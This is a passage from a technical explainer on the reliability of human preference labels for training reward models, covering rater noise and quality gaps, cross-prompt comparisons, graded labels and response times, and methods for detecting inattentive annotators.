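|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64.8% | 56.4% |
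| 1 | 75.0% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 79.5% |
| 4 | 92.2% | 89.0% |
| 10 | 96.8% | 95.5% |

The ratio k equals the median gap divided by the rater's 75% threshold. So a rater averages 75% on same-policy pairs exactly when half of the pairs have gaps wider than the threshold.

Average accuracy approaches 100% slowly because some pairs are close in quality however large the spread. On a single pair with a gap of four thresholds, a rater with no lapses is right 99.7% of the time, but when the *median* gap is four thresholds, average accuracy is only 92%. For large k the error rate is roughly 1/(πk), so halving it requires twice the spread or half the noise. Reaching 90% accuracy requires a k of about 3, and reaching 99% requires about 32.

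### Converting agreement into accuracy

Both formulas depend only on k, so an agreement rate can be converted into an accuracy. OpenAI's researchers agreed on about 65% of pairs from one RL policy, for which the formulas give k ≈ 0.91 and an accuracy of about 73.5%. They agreed on 73% of pairs from one supervised model, which gives k ≈ 1.40 and an accuracy of about 80%. The 73% has a standard error of four points, which makes the 80% uncertain by about three points either way.

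A simpler conversion, which assumes that every pair is equally hard, gives higher accuracies of 77% and 84%. Both conversions assume that the raters' errors are independent on any given pair, but the simpler one doesn't account for errors clustering in the close pairs. Two raters who are right about all the easy pairs and guess on the rest agree more often than two raters with the same overall accuracy whose errors are spread evenly across pairs. Accuracy of 80% therefore corresponds to about 73% agreement here, compared with 68% if the errors were spread evenly.

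Converting agreement to accuracy is unreliable, mainly because raters share errors. A shared preference for longer summaries, for example, makes their noise correlated. If c is the share of the noise variance that the raters have in common, the correlation between their perceived gaps becomes (k² + c)/(1 + k²). Agreement rates alone cannot determine c, yet the implied accuracy depends heavily on it. At 65% agreement, the implied accuracy falls from 73.5% when c = 0 to 67.5% when c = 0.25, and to barely above 50% when c = 0.45.

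Two smaller problems also make the converted accuracy too high. OpenAI excluded comparisons in which either person was indifferent. The spread also varies between prompts, and averaging over easy and hard prompts raises agreement more than it raises accuracy. Lapses by raters make the converted accuracy slightly too low. If both raters answered 10% of comparisons at random, 65% agreement would imply 73.9% accuracy.

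So 73.5% and 80% are better read as the accuracy the researchers would have had if they shared no mistakes. The conversion also applies only to pairs from the same policy. When a model's summary is compared with a human reference, one source may be better on average, in which case the gaps no longer centre on zero.

### Only the ratio can be recovered

Labels alone can't separate a rater's sensitivity from the size of the quality gaps. This is also true of averages over same-policy pairs, because accuracy and agreement depend on s and σ only through their ratio. Sun and colleagues note the same about their version, in which the spread and the rater's sensitivity appear only as the product βs. They describe better annotators and more varied responses as "always coupled", since either one improves the labels.

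For the OpenAI figures, a k of 1.40 instead of 0.91 could come from a spread 1.5 times as wide, two-thirds as much rater noise, or some of each. The labels can't confirm that the noise is the same for both kinds of pair, though that seems a natural assumption when the same researchers label both. The noise could differ if, for example, one model's summaries were harder to read or contained errors that were harder to spot.

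Only the ratio of spread to noise, k, can be estimated from the labels, but a reference measure of quality makes it possible to separate the two. Suppose an expert panel scores many responses to each prompt on a 10-point scale and finds a spread of 0.8 points, and the estimate of k from the labels is 1.4. The noise in one impression is then 0.8/1.4, or about 0.57 points, and the rater's threshold is about 0.55 points. Those numbers describe the rater and could be used to predict accuracy on pairs from another model. The panel's own noise widens the measured spread, so it has to be subtracted before the calculation.

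### When answers are simply right or wrong

A normal distribution is a poor description of quality when a maths answer is correct or it isn't. Let p be the probability that the model answers a given question correctly. Two independent samples are both right with probability p² and both wrong with probability (1 − p)². That leaves

2p(1 − p)

as the share of pairs that contain one right answer and one wrong one. It is at most 50%, when p = 0.5, and falls to 18% at p = 0.9 and 2% at p = 0.99. (The variance of a right-or-wrong score is p(1 − p), so the share of mixed pairs is simply 2s².)

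On all the other pairs, neither response is better by this standard, but raters must still choose one. Two raters who each pick the correct answer in 95% of mixed pairs and guess on ties will agree on 70% of pairs when p = 0.5 and on 57% when p = 0.9, although they are equally good at spotting errors in both cases. In practice, raters would probably choose the clearer or longer answer on ties instead of guessing, so the labels would mostly record preferences about style.

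The share of mixed pairs depends on the model's success rate on each question, not just its average. A model with an average success rate of 50% could be right half the time on every question, which would make 50% of pairs mixed. If it instead succeeds 90% of the time on half of the questions and 10% of the time on the rest, only 18% are mixed. If it always succeeds on half of the questions and always fails on the others, no pairs are mixed. The benchmark average therefore gives only an upper limit on the share of useful pairs, and the real share may be far below it.

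### How training changes the spread

If further training halved the quality spread and left the raters unchanged, k would fall from 1.4 to 0.7 and accuracy from 80% to 69%. The available evidence on whether training narrows the spread is mostly about the diversity of the text, which isn't the same as the spread of its quality.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows two related models, Think and Instruct, through supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), then direct preference optimization (DPO, which trains the model on preference labels without a separate reward model) and reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's diversity in Think, averaged over 15 tasks. After the same stage, Instruct's diversity was 38% below the base model's. DPO then removed more diversity from Instruct than from Think, which had little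 left. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct's supervised fine-tuning started from the Think model, which had already lost diversity.

The Think results show that much of the loss of diversity can happen before any preference labels are used. When it does, the pairs that a developer samples for labelling already come from a narrowed model. A common explanation is that the preference labels cause the loss. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026), which proposes a new measure of diversity, predicts a drop in diversity at the DPO stage of another model, OLMo-2-7B, because preference data contain a bias towards typical text.

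Responses can differ widely in text without differing much in quality, and vice versa. Ten different explanations of the same correct proof are diverse but equal in quality, while a single wrong sign can make one of two nearly identical proofs worthless. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* offers weak evidence of this, since its models still made logically distinct claims after training even though they lost diversity on other measures. Published measurements of quality spread before and after training are hard to find.

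Training can also widen the spread of quality. If a model's success rate on a hard problem rises from 10% to 50%, the share of mixed pairs (one success and one failure) rises from 18% to 50%, and falls only with further improvement. On some maths and coding tasks, DPO slightly increased text diversity in the Think model. This is consistent with a wider spread of quality on hard problems but doesn't establish it.

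### Comparing answers to different prompts

If responses to one prompt are too similar, a developer could widen the gaps by pairing responses to different prompts. The rater would see two questions, each with its own answer, and choose the better answer. Sun and colleagues prove that these cross-prompt pairs produce labels that are at least as accurate on average, under certain conditions:

- For every prompt, the distribution of quality has the same symmetric, single-peaked shape. Its centre and width can differ from prompt to prompt.
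- The accuracy function ξ is smooth, increasing and concave, meaning that each extra bit of gap adds less accuracy than the one before.
- The same ξ applies to both kinds of pair.

The proof has two parts. First, prompts differ in the average quality of their responses, which tends to widen the gap between responses to different prompts and makes the better one easier to identify. Second, prompts differ in the spread of their responses' quality. Pairing a response from a prompt with a wide spread with one from a prompt with a narrow spread gives labels at least as accurate, on average, as pairing responses within each prompt. Accuracy rises along a concave curve as gaps widen, so widening the narrow gaps raises accuracy more than narrowing the wide ones lowers it.

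The benefit depends on how much average quality varies between prompts. Suppose this variation is also normal, with standard deviation m, and that same-prompt labels are 75% accurate. If m = s, k increases by a factor of √2 and accuracy rises to 80%. If m = 2s, accuracy rises to 87%.

The concavity condition fails for some raters. A rater with a strong position bias stays near 50% accuracy, averaged over both orders, until the quality gap is large enough to counter the bias. The curve of accuracy against the gap therefore bends upward before it flattens, so the theorem doesn't apply.

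#### The experiments

Sun and colleagues tested cross-prompt pairs with the simulated raters described above. They sampled ten responses to each of roughly 40,000 prompts per data set, from three open language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and LLaMA 3 8B) and a fine-tuned version of each. They trained reward models on 40,000 labels from either same-prompt or cross-prompt pairs. They then used each reward model to pick the best of 500 new responses to a test prompt, and rated the pick with the original scoring model. Cross-prompt labels gave better results for both data sets.

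They then deliberately varied the gaps. In one condition, each same-prompt pair contained the two middle-ranked responses out of ten. Reward models trained on these pairs often failed to improve the choice of responses, and cross-prompt pairs helped a great deal. In another condition, each same-prompt pair contained the best and worst of the ten. The advantage of cross-prompt pairs shrank, though they did no obvious harm. Overall, cross-prompt pairs helped more when the average gap within same-prompt pairs was smaller.

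Sun and colleagues report that random same-prompt pairs had average gaps similar to those of the middle-ranked pairs, and conclude that ordinary preference data probably lack variety in the same way. This similarity is surprising if quality is roughly normally distributed. The two middle responses out of ten should then differ by about 0.25s on average, two random ones by 1.13s, and the best and worst by 3.08s, so random pairs should have gaps more than four times as wide as the middle-ranked pairs. The two averages may have looked similar only in comparison with the best-and-worst pairs, or the scores may have been far from normal. Either way, the middle-ranked condition is probably a harsher test than ordinary sampling.

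A reward model supplied the true qualities, a formula turned the gaps into noisy labels, and the same reward model scored the outcome. The experiments show that cross-prompt pairs help if a rater's accuracy depends on the gap in the assumed way. Because no humans took part, the experiments can't show whether people's accuracy depends on the gap in that way.

The paper also gives a reason not to seek wide gaps for their own sake. Its bound on the error in a reward model's estimated score difference contains the factor 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is now roughly the probability that the rater picks a given response. That factor is 4 for an evenly matched pair and about 100 when the choice is 99% certain. Once raters always pick the same response, their labels no longer show *how much* better it is. Sun and colleagues therefore advise comparing responses that are relatively close in reward, which seems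 to conflict with their case for cross-prompt pairs. Both can hold if same-prompt gaps are usually so small that widening them still leaves most choices uncertain.

#### Is it still the same task?

On their project page, Sun, Shen and Ton compare prompts to cities and responses to each city's young football players. Matches within a city rank its own players, but only matches between cities show how players compare overall. They concede that some prompts are easier than others, but argue that cross-prompt comparisons still teach a reward model what makes responses helpful in general.

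Responses to different prompts are harder to compare than responses to the same prompt. A rater who compares a cake recipe with an explanation of a tax form has to decide what makes one answer better than the other. One rater might favor the answer to the harder question, another might choose the answer that came closer to the best possible one, and a third might simply prefer the recipe. These differences add noise that the theorem leaves out, because it gives same-prompt and different-prompt pairs the same accuracy curve.

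Under the normal model, cross-prompt pairs widen the typical quality gap by a factor of √(1 + m²/s²), so they stop helping once the noise grows by the same factor. If average quality varies as much between prompts as quality does within a prompt (m = s), that is a 41% increase in noise. An increase that large doesn't seem implausible when raters are asked the odd question of which response is better across two different prompts, but only an experiment with human raters could measure it.

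Even an accurate cross-prompt label may reflect the prompts more than the quality of the answers. If m = 2s, four-fifths of the variance in the gap comes from the prompts and one-fifth from how well the model answered them, so a rater could get most labels right by noticing which question was easier. That doesn't help a reward model choose among several answers to a single question. The simulated reward models did improve at this task, so the labels must also have carried enough information about the answers, at least when the rater was a formula that could easily compare answers to unrelated prompts.

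## Graded labels and response times: raters' own reports of the gap

A developer without a reference measure can ask raters how far apart two responses seemed. OpenAI's labelers answered that question on a 9-point confidence scale, and several later projects collected graded labels, which record both a choice and its strength. Sorting pairs by these grades produces a curve that resembles an accuracy curve, but its horizontal axis shows the gaps that raters reported.

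### Llama 2: four grades

Meta trained its Llama 2-Chat models on more than a million comparisons (Touvron and colleagues, *Llama 2*, 2023). Annotators wrote a prompt and read two responses from different variants of the model. They had to pick one and mark it as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure".

Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and tested both on comparisons held out from each weekly batch. The table shows how often each model scored the annotator's choice higher.

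| Annotator's grade | Helpfulness model, helpfulness pairs | Safety model, safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

The overall rates are only 1.3 points apart, although the safety model did better in every band and almost 14 points better in the top one. The safety pairs must therefore include more close calls. If they had the same mix of grades as the helpfulness pairs, the safety model's overall rate would be 68% or 69%. (The paper doesn't print the mix, but the helpfulness rates and their average limit what it can be.)

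Annotators also recorded whether each safety response was safe. In 18% of the pairs, the chosen response was safe and the other wasn't. The safety model matched the annotators' choices in 94.3% of those pairs, but in only 56.9% of pairs where both responses were safe and 59.9% where both were unsafe.

Over 14 batches, the share of "negligibly better / unsure" grades grew sharply and the share of "significantly better" grades fell. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to the models improving, which made their responses harder to tell apart. Over the same period they also hired more annotators and asked for harder prompts, so better models may not explain the whole shift.

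The team also used the grades in training, requiring a wider score difference on pairs with stronger grades. With the larger of the two margins they tried, the helpfulness model's rate rose from 79.1% to 80.7% in the top band and fell from 54.5% to 54.3% in the bottom one.

### HelpSteer2-Preference: seven options

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes an Nvidia data set in which three to five annotators judged most pairs. They first rated each response on several 5-point scales, including helpfulness, and then chose one of seven options. Six ran from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no "equally good" option at zero, to discourage annotators from staying neutral. The seventh, "neither response is valid", was for pairs so bad that picking a winner would be pointless.

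For each pair, the team took the three most similar ratings, averaged them and rounded to a whole number.

| Overall preference | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| None (average rounds to zero) | 22% |
| Slightly better | 33% |
| Better | about 28% |
| Much better | about 17% |

The last two shares are approximate because the paper's text doesn't give them separately, so they were calculated from the reported standard deviation of 1.72. Annotators could not choose a tie, but averaging their ratings produced ties in more than a fifth of pairs. For example, two votes of "slightly better" for one response and one for the other average to a third of a point, which rounds to zero. The team dropped the tied pairs from training.

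Wang and colleagues measured reliability with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The weighting penalizes a disagreement between −3 and 3 much more than one between −1 and 1. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw ratings. Keeping only each pair's three most similar ratings, and dropping the 10% of pairs where even those were more than two points apart, raised it to 0.843. Then removing the pairs whose ratings averaged zero raised it to 0.878.

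The two higher values are poor evidence that the annotators were reliable, because the filter keeps only ratings that agree with each other. If four people answer −3, 1, 1 and 2, it removes the −3, which came from the most certain of the four, and the remaining ratings look like a consensus. The relevant value for individual annotators is 0.489.

The overall preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the two helpfulness ratings. The same people gave both judgments in one sitting, so this correlation is weaker support than it seems. The comparisons did add information beyond the ratings, since annotators showed an overall preference in 45.5% of cases where two responses had the same helpfulness rating.

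The preference strengths also helped somewhat in training. A standard Bradley–Terry reward model scored 91.5 on RewardBench, a test of reward models, and adding a margin like Llama 2's left the score unchanged. Weighting each pair by its preference strength raised the score to 92.7.

### What accuracy by band measures

The Llama 2 percentages measure how often a trained model agrees with an annotator, grouped by how certain the annotator was. The same judgment determines both the preference label and the group. An annotator who confidently picks the worse response therefore rates it "significantly better", as if it were better by a wide margin.

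Two imaginary raters show why this matters. Each sorts pairs into four equal groups by how strong the preference felt.

- The first rater judges quality, with noise as large as the typical gap (k = 1 in the earlier notation). The reward model in this case ranks responses perfectly by quality.
- The second rater always prefers the longer response, and length here has nothing to do with quality. The reward model has learned to estimate length from this rater's labels, with errors as large as the typical difference in length.

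With normal distributions throughout, the results are:

| Strength of preference | Model agrees with rater (both cases) | First rater's labels correct | Second rater's labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest quarter | 56% | 56% | 50% |
| Second quarter | 69% | 69% | 50% |
| Third quarter | 81% | 81% | 50% |
| Strongest quarter | 94% | 94% | 50% |

Agreement rises in the same way for a rater who can judge quality and for one who can't. Distinguishing the two raters requires a reference measure independent of them. The Llama 2 reward models were trained on labels from the same pool of annotators who supplied the test labels, so they could have picked up any habits the annotators shared.

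Stated strength is misleading even for the first rater, because the true gaps average half the size of the gaps this rater perceives. Among the quarter of labels with the highest stated strength, about one in 16 is wrong, mostly because unusually large noise made a near-tie look one-sided. A plot of accuracy against stated strength would show these errors at apparently wide gaps, where they might be mistaken for lapses.

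In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, raters repeated their "much better" choices more consistently than their "slightly better" ones, which suggests that stronger stated preferences are more stable. But consistency doesn't show that the choices are accurate, since a rater who always prefers the longer response would also be perfectly consistent.

### Do raters mean the same thing by "much better"?

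For the workshop paper *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 people from a graduate computer science course judge 720 pairs of responses from an Anthropic data set. Two people judged each pair, and each could choose either response or neither. Those who chose a response also said whether it was a little better or much better.

The two annotators made the same choice (first, second or neither) on 59% of pairs. Weighted kappa was 0.40 for direction alone and 0.43 for direction and strength combined. On 13% of pairs, they chose opposite responses and at least one called their choice much better. At least one annotator was wrong on each of these pairs, unless the two wanted different things from a response.

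The same people also rated each response separately, at a different time and with the items reshuffled. The difference between a person's two ratings correlated at only 0.55 with the strength of preference that person had stated in the direct comparison. Wang and colleagues' correlation of 0.90 came from averages over several people who gave both kinds of judgment together, which probably explains much of the gap between the two correlations.

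Dsouza and Kovatchev then collected labels from language models. These correlated moderately with people's choices of the better response but agreed little with their ratings of *how much* better it was. One likely reason is that "much better" has no fixed meaning, so raters can rank responses the same way and still use the scale differently. The human annotators agreed only modestly with each other, so a model couldn't have matched them closely. Still, a developer who trusts an LLM judge's choices shouldn't assume that its ratings of preference strength can replace human ratings.

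### Why close choices take longer

Response time may indicate the quality gap without requiring another question. The usual explanation for slow decisions is the drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, the rater keeps a running total of noisy evidence, which drifts towards the better response at a speed proportional to the gap, and answers once the total reaches one of two boundaries. The narrower the gap, the more the noise affects the total's path, so decisions take longer and are more often wrong.

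If the total starts midway between the boundaries, accuracy follows the same logistic curve as in the Bradley–Terry model. Moving the boundaries further apart makes the curve steeper, so a rater can gain sensitivity just by taking more time. The average decision time at a given gap, as a fraction of the time for an exact tie, is

2(2p − 1)/ln(p/(1 − p))

where p is accuracy at that gap.

| Accuracy at this gap | Average decision time, relative to a tie |
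|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 75% | 91% |
| 90% | 73% |
| 95% | 61% |
| 99% | 43% |

On average, raters judge a pair at their threshold only 9% faster than a tie. Decision time is therefore a poor guide to which difficult pairs are closest, though it can separate obvious pairs from difficult ones. Times for individual decisions also vary widely.

### ResponseRank

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, propose a way to train on response times without assuming that ten seconds means the same thing for everyone:

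1. Group comparisons in which times should be comparable, such as one annotator's judgments of texts of similar length.
2. Within each group, rank the comparisons from fastest to slowest, treating faster choices as stronger preferences.
3. Train the reward model so that the score differences between chosen and rejected responses follow this ranking and stay above zero.

Take a group of two comparisons. If the score difference is d₁ for the faster one and d₂ for the slower one, the model assigns the ranking a probability of

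e^(d₁)/(e^(d₁) + e^(d₂) + 1) × e^(d₂)/(e^(d₂) + 1)

and training makes that probability as high as possible. The 1 represents a difference of zero, which has to come last. With a single comparison, only a factor like the second one is left, and that is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Because the method uses only the order within each group, a slow annotator's times never compete with a fast one's.

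#### Simulated raters

Kaufmann and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data with known quality, in 100 runs of 50 training comparisons each. They multiplied the response times in each of five groups by a random factor to imitate annotators who work at different speeds. The table shows how often the trained model picked the better item in new pairs.

| Simulated choices and times | Bradley–Terry | ResponseRank | ResponseRank without groups | ResponseRank with shuffled times |
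|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 77.7% | 82.1% | 73.3% | 69.0% |
| Bradley–Terry choices, noisy times | 76.9% | 80.8% | 71.0% | 67.3% |
| Drift-diffusion | 76.3% | 77.7% | 69.9% | 67.2% |

ResponseRank matched the ordinary model's results with 61% to 83% of the data. Without the groups, it did worse than a model that ignored response times. The gain was smallest for the drift-diffusion raters, whose response times were the noisiest. They are probably the most realistic of the three, since psychologists have tested the drift-diffusion model extensively.

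#### Real annotators

The next test used MultiPref, a data set in which four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs and marked each preference as clear or slight. The data set also records the time they spent. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on one randomly chosen label per pair, ranking the comparisons by different signals. They repeated the training on 30 random splits of the data and tested the models on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2.

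| Signal of strength | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6 |
| Random ranking | 47.7 |
| Response time | 47.2 |
| Stated strength, clear or slight | 53.2 |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6 |

Response time did no better than a random ranking. The 0.6-point gain from stated strength wasn't statistically significant. Agreement gave a clear improvement, and the model that used it needed about 30% fewer pairs to match the ordinary model. Unlike the other two signals, agreement didn't need grouping by annotator, because it describes the pair rather than one person's speed or use of a scale.

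Using fewer pairs doesn't reduce the labour, though, because the agreement score uses four judgments per pair and the ordinary model used only one. Kaufmann and colleagues partly addressed this difference by giving the ordinary model the same information as probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels. Its score rose by only half a point, within the noise, so the ranking method probably accounts for some of the gain.

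They also trained simulated robots and a driving agent, using true differences in reward as the strength signal. The results generally favoured ResponseRank, but the differences often fell within the margin of error. These experiments test the training method under ideal conditions and provide no evidence about human response times.

### The gap or the length of the text?

In MultiPref, response time mostly tracks text length. For a typical annotator, time correlated at 0.47 with length and at only −0.08 with consensus, the best available stand-in for strength of preference, so choices were only slightly faster when consensus was stronger. Comparing only texts of similar length weakened the second correlation to −0.05. Longer texts also had slightly weaker consensus, so length explains part of the small correlation between time and consensus.

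This is unsurprising, since the differences in decision time should be small. Reading two 200-word answers takes more than a minute and a half at an ordinary pace, so a few extra seconds of hesitation are hard to detect. The recorded time also includes the time MultiPref's annotators spent rating helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and justifying their answers. Consensus among four people is a noisy measure too, which would weaken any correlation, but probably not enough to hide a strong one.

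Response times might reflect the quality gap better if the software started timing after the rater had finished reading. Kaufmann and colleagues also suggest trying data sets with simpler annotation tasks. Their simulations show that response times help if they reflect the gap, but the only human data they tested suggest that ordinary annotation times barely reflect it.

### What a "tie" option adds

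Raters often choose a tie when they have the option. Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators expressed no preference 20% of the time, and 26% of the MultiPref annotations were ties. A forced choice would have turned each of these judgments into an ordinary label. With forced choices alone, it takes about 100 votes on a pair to establish that people split evenly, to within ten percentage points either way, and most training sets have one vote per pair.

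In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) treat a label as an estimate of the share of people who prefer the first response. "Better" counts as 1, "same" as 0.5 and "worse" as 0. If 80% of people would choose the first response when forced to pick, forced labels favour it 80% of the time and the other response 20% of the time. With ties allowed, 60% "better" and 40% "same" would give the same average, and no label would favour the less popular response.

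They prove that finer scales like this reduce a standard measure of a model's tendency to fit noise, if the labels are right on average about the population's preferences. In their experiments, finer scales produced more accurate reward models, and including some tied pairs helped. They contrast this with Llama 3, whose developers collected four grades, merged the top two and discarded the rest.

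Liu and colleagues also suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that response. This would give the phrase a fixed meaning, and 75% is also the level that defines the threshold here. But annotators would have to guess which response other people would prefer, and the more popular response isn't necessarily better.

A tie option also has drawbacks. Each rater decides how small a difference counts as a tie, so a cautious rater and a bold one will produce different labels even if they are equally sensitive to differences in quality. Raters may also choose "same" because the responses are equally good, because they can't tell, or because they have no view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators often answer without a real opinion, especially on questions of value. When they removed the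 most inconsistent annotators, the majority judgment on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. A separate "no opinion" option would keep at least some of these answers from being recorded as ties.

Ties can also hide weak preferences that a forced choice would record. Llama 2's annotators had to choose a response but could mark the choice as "negligibly better / unsure". The reward models matched about 55% of the choices in that band, slightly more than chance, so those labels contain some information, though it may concern length or style as much as quality.

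## Annotators who answer at random: errors that a wide gap does not remove

A tie option doesn't identify inattentive annotators, because they will still click something. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, allowed for this when they trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Their contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better clip in each pair, taking three to five seconds on average. They could also call the clips equal or say that they couldn't compare them.

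The team fitted the Bradley–Terry model to these choices with one change. They assumed "a 10% chance that the human responds uniformly at random". Their reason was that human raters have a constant probability of making an error, which doesn't fall to zero as the difference in reward becomes extreme. The probability of choosing the first clip is then

P(first chosen) = 0.05 + 0.9/(1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

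where r₁ and r₂ are the clips' total predicted rewards. This is the choice curve with λ = 0.1, which caps accuracy at 95% however large the difference.

Assuming that annotators answer at random 10% of the time limits the effect of mistaken labels on the reward model. Suppose the model scores one clip 10 points higher and the annotator picks the other. Under the plain Bradley–Terry model, the training loss for that label is about 10, and training pulls the two scores together almost as strongly as a single label can. With the 10% assumption, the loss is about 3 and the pull is more than a thousand times weaker. The drawback is that a correct label has just as little effect when the reward model scores the worse clip much higher.

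*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that Christiano and colleagues don't say how they chose 10% as the share of random answers, and it tries a version that estimates this share from the data.

Other researchers simulate careless raters by reversing some answers. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for reinforcement learning from preferences, gives its simulated teachers a sensitivity β and, separately, a probability of recording the opposite choice. Reversing 10% of answers has the same effect as randomizing 20% and caps accuracy at 90%. A "10% error rate" can therefore mean a ceiling of 95% if those answers are random, or 90% if they are reversed.

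### Commitment as a probability

More recent work treats the lapse rate as something that differs between annotators. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe an annotator who considers a pair properly with probability θ and otherwise flips a coin. When paying attention, the annotator picks the first response with the true preference probability, p. This gives

P(first chosen) = θp + (1 − θ)/2

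so λ = 1 − θ. (The paper writes η for θ.) Here p is the share of the whole population that would prefer the first response, not the chance of being right by a reference measure. An annotator with θ = 1 therefore behaves like a random member of that population, including any mistakes its members tend to make.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) presents the same model and a second one, in which θ multiplies the difference in reward between the two responses and so acts as the sensitivity, β. Both models produce coin flips at θ = 0 and ideal labels at θ = 1, but in between they describe different faults. At θ = 0.8, the annotator in the first model ignores a fifth of the pairs, while the annotator in the second considers every pair but is worse at telling the responses apart.

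### The same score from two different faults

Random answering and low sensitivity are almost impossible to distinguish on close pairs. If a rater would be right 60% of the time when attentive but answers 20% of comparisons at random (λ = 0.2), the rater's score is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 50% = 58%. A rater who never answers at random but has only 80% of the first rater's sensitivity also scores 58%.

The table follows both raters to wider gaps on a logistic curve, with the original gap as the unit.

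| Gap | Careless rater, when attentive | Careless rater, overall | Careful, less sensitive rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% |
| 3 | 77.1% | 71.7% | 72.6% |
| 5 | 88.4% | 80.7% | 83.5% |
| 10 | 98.3% | 88.6% | 96.2% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 90.0% | 99.8% |

As the gap widens, the careless rater's accuracy levels off at 90%, while the careful rater's approaches 100%. When the gap is near zero, accuracy depends only on (1 − λ)β, which is the same for both raters.

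At three times the original gap, it would take roughly 30,000 labels with known answers to tell these two raters apart with a 5% chance of error either way. At 20 times the gap, 29 labels are enough. If a single mistake means failure, the careless rater fails 95% of the time and the careful one passes 96% of the time. (A later section estimates λ and β together.)

### Checking annotators against experts

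Close pairs also weaken ordinary quality control, in which an expert relabels some of an annotator's pairs and counts the matches. If the expert picks the first response with probability pₑ, the chance of a match in *How Humans Help LLMs* is

1/2 + 2θ(p − ½)(pₑ − ½)

When p and pₑ are both 0.6, a fully committed annotator matches the expert 52% of the time, and an annotator with θ = 0.8 matches 51.6% of the time. When both are 0.99, the rates are 98% and 88%.

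The team used preference probabilities from four data sets, some of them estimated with reward models, to calculate how many labels an expert would have to check. For three of the data sets, where most pairs are close calls, the expert would have to check 100 to 500 labels to bring the error down to a reasonable level. The fourth has clearer pairs and needs far fewer. Real audits would probably need more, because the team assumed that the auditor knows the true preference probabilities. If an annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, the expert has to check several hundred of them. The team points out that a company that could afford this could hire the experts to do the labelling instead.

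### Checking annotators against themselves

The alternative they propose is a self-consistency check. The annotator sees some pairs twice, and the company counts how often the two answers match. The expected rate is

1/2 + θ(1 − u)/2

where u is the probability that an attentive annotator's second answer is effectively a guess. If u is zero, 90% consistency implies θ = 0.8. By the team's calculations, these checks often need fewer labels than an expert audit, especially when most pairs are close, because the annotator's taste doesn't have to match anyone else's. The comparison comes from the model's formulas and not from a trial with annotators.

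An annotator with θ = 1 and u = 0.2 could also produce 90% consistency. The team argues that u should be small and doesn't let it vary with the closeness of the pair. That is reasonable if a 60/40 split means that 60% of people always prefer one response. But if each rater wavers, as in Thurstone's model, even an attentive rater who picks one response 60% of the time will give the same answer twice only 52% of the time.

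In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants made the same choice only 68% of the time after three days. If u = 0, that implies θ = 0.36, meaning that participants answered at random on nearly two-thirds of comparisons. Wavering on close pairs more plausibly explains much of the inconsistency.

The formula also allows for lapses on only one of the two viewings, unless u accounts for the rest. If the annotator is equally likely to lapse on both viewings, θ should be squared. An annotator with θ = 0.8 and no wavering would then be consistent 82% of the time, and the formula would give θ as 0.64. The check also misses an annotator who always clicks the left-hand response, since that annotator is perfectly consistent unless the software swaps the order.

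### Golden questions

A golden question is an item whose answer the company already knows, mixed in with the ordinary work. Liu, Cai and colleagues argue that the answer should be certain and that the question should look like all the others, so that annotators can't save their effort for the questions that affect their pay. To find suitable pairs, they suggest running a reward model over the unlabelled data and having experts check the pairs on which it is most confident. On most of the six data sets they tried, the reward model matched the recorded label for more than 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth.

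They tested the idea on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. Each person chose the safer response in each of nine pairs. Two of the pairs were golden questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For 45 people, the golden questions were ordinary pairs with an obvious answer. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added sentence telling them which response to select. The table shows accuracy on the remaining seven pairs.

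| Type of golden question | People who got both right | People who missed at least one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking pair | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Pair with an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude that ordinary-looking questions are better at identifying good annotators. The evidence for this is weak, because the two differences are 4.1 points apart and, with seven answers per person, the standard error of that figure is at least 5 points, whatever the group sizes. Two questions are also a poor test of one person. Someone with λ = 0.2 gets both right 81% of the time, and someone who clicks at random does so 25% of the time. The paper recommends using between a few tens and a hundred questions.

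The other seven pairs were also easy, because the researchers kept only those where a reward model gave the recorded choice a probability above 90%. The experiment therefore suggests that people who get some easy pairs wrong are more likely to get other easy pairs wrong, but it can't show how well anyone would do on close pairs.

Easy golden questions generally measure attention rather than sensitivity, because almost all mistakes at a very wide gap are lapses. A careful rater with half the sensitivity of the careless rater in the earlier table would get 98% of pairs right at a gap of 20, but only 55% at a gap of 1. That rater would score very well on easy golden questions but contribute little on the close pairs that make up much of an ordinary data set.

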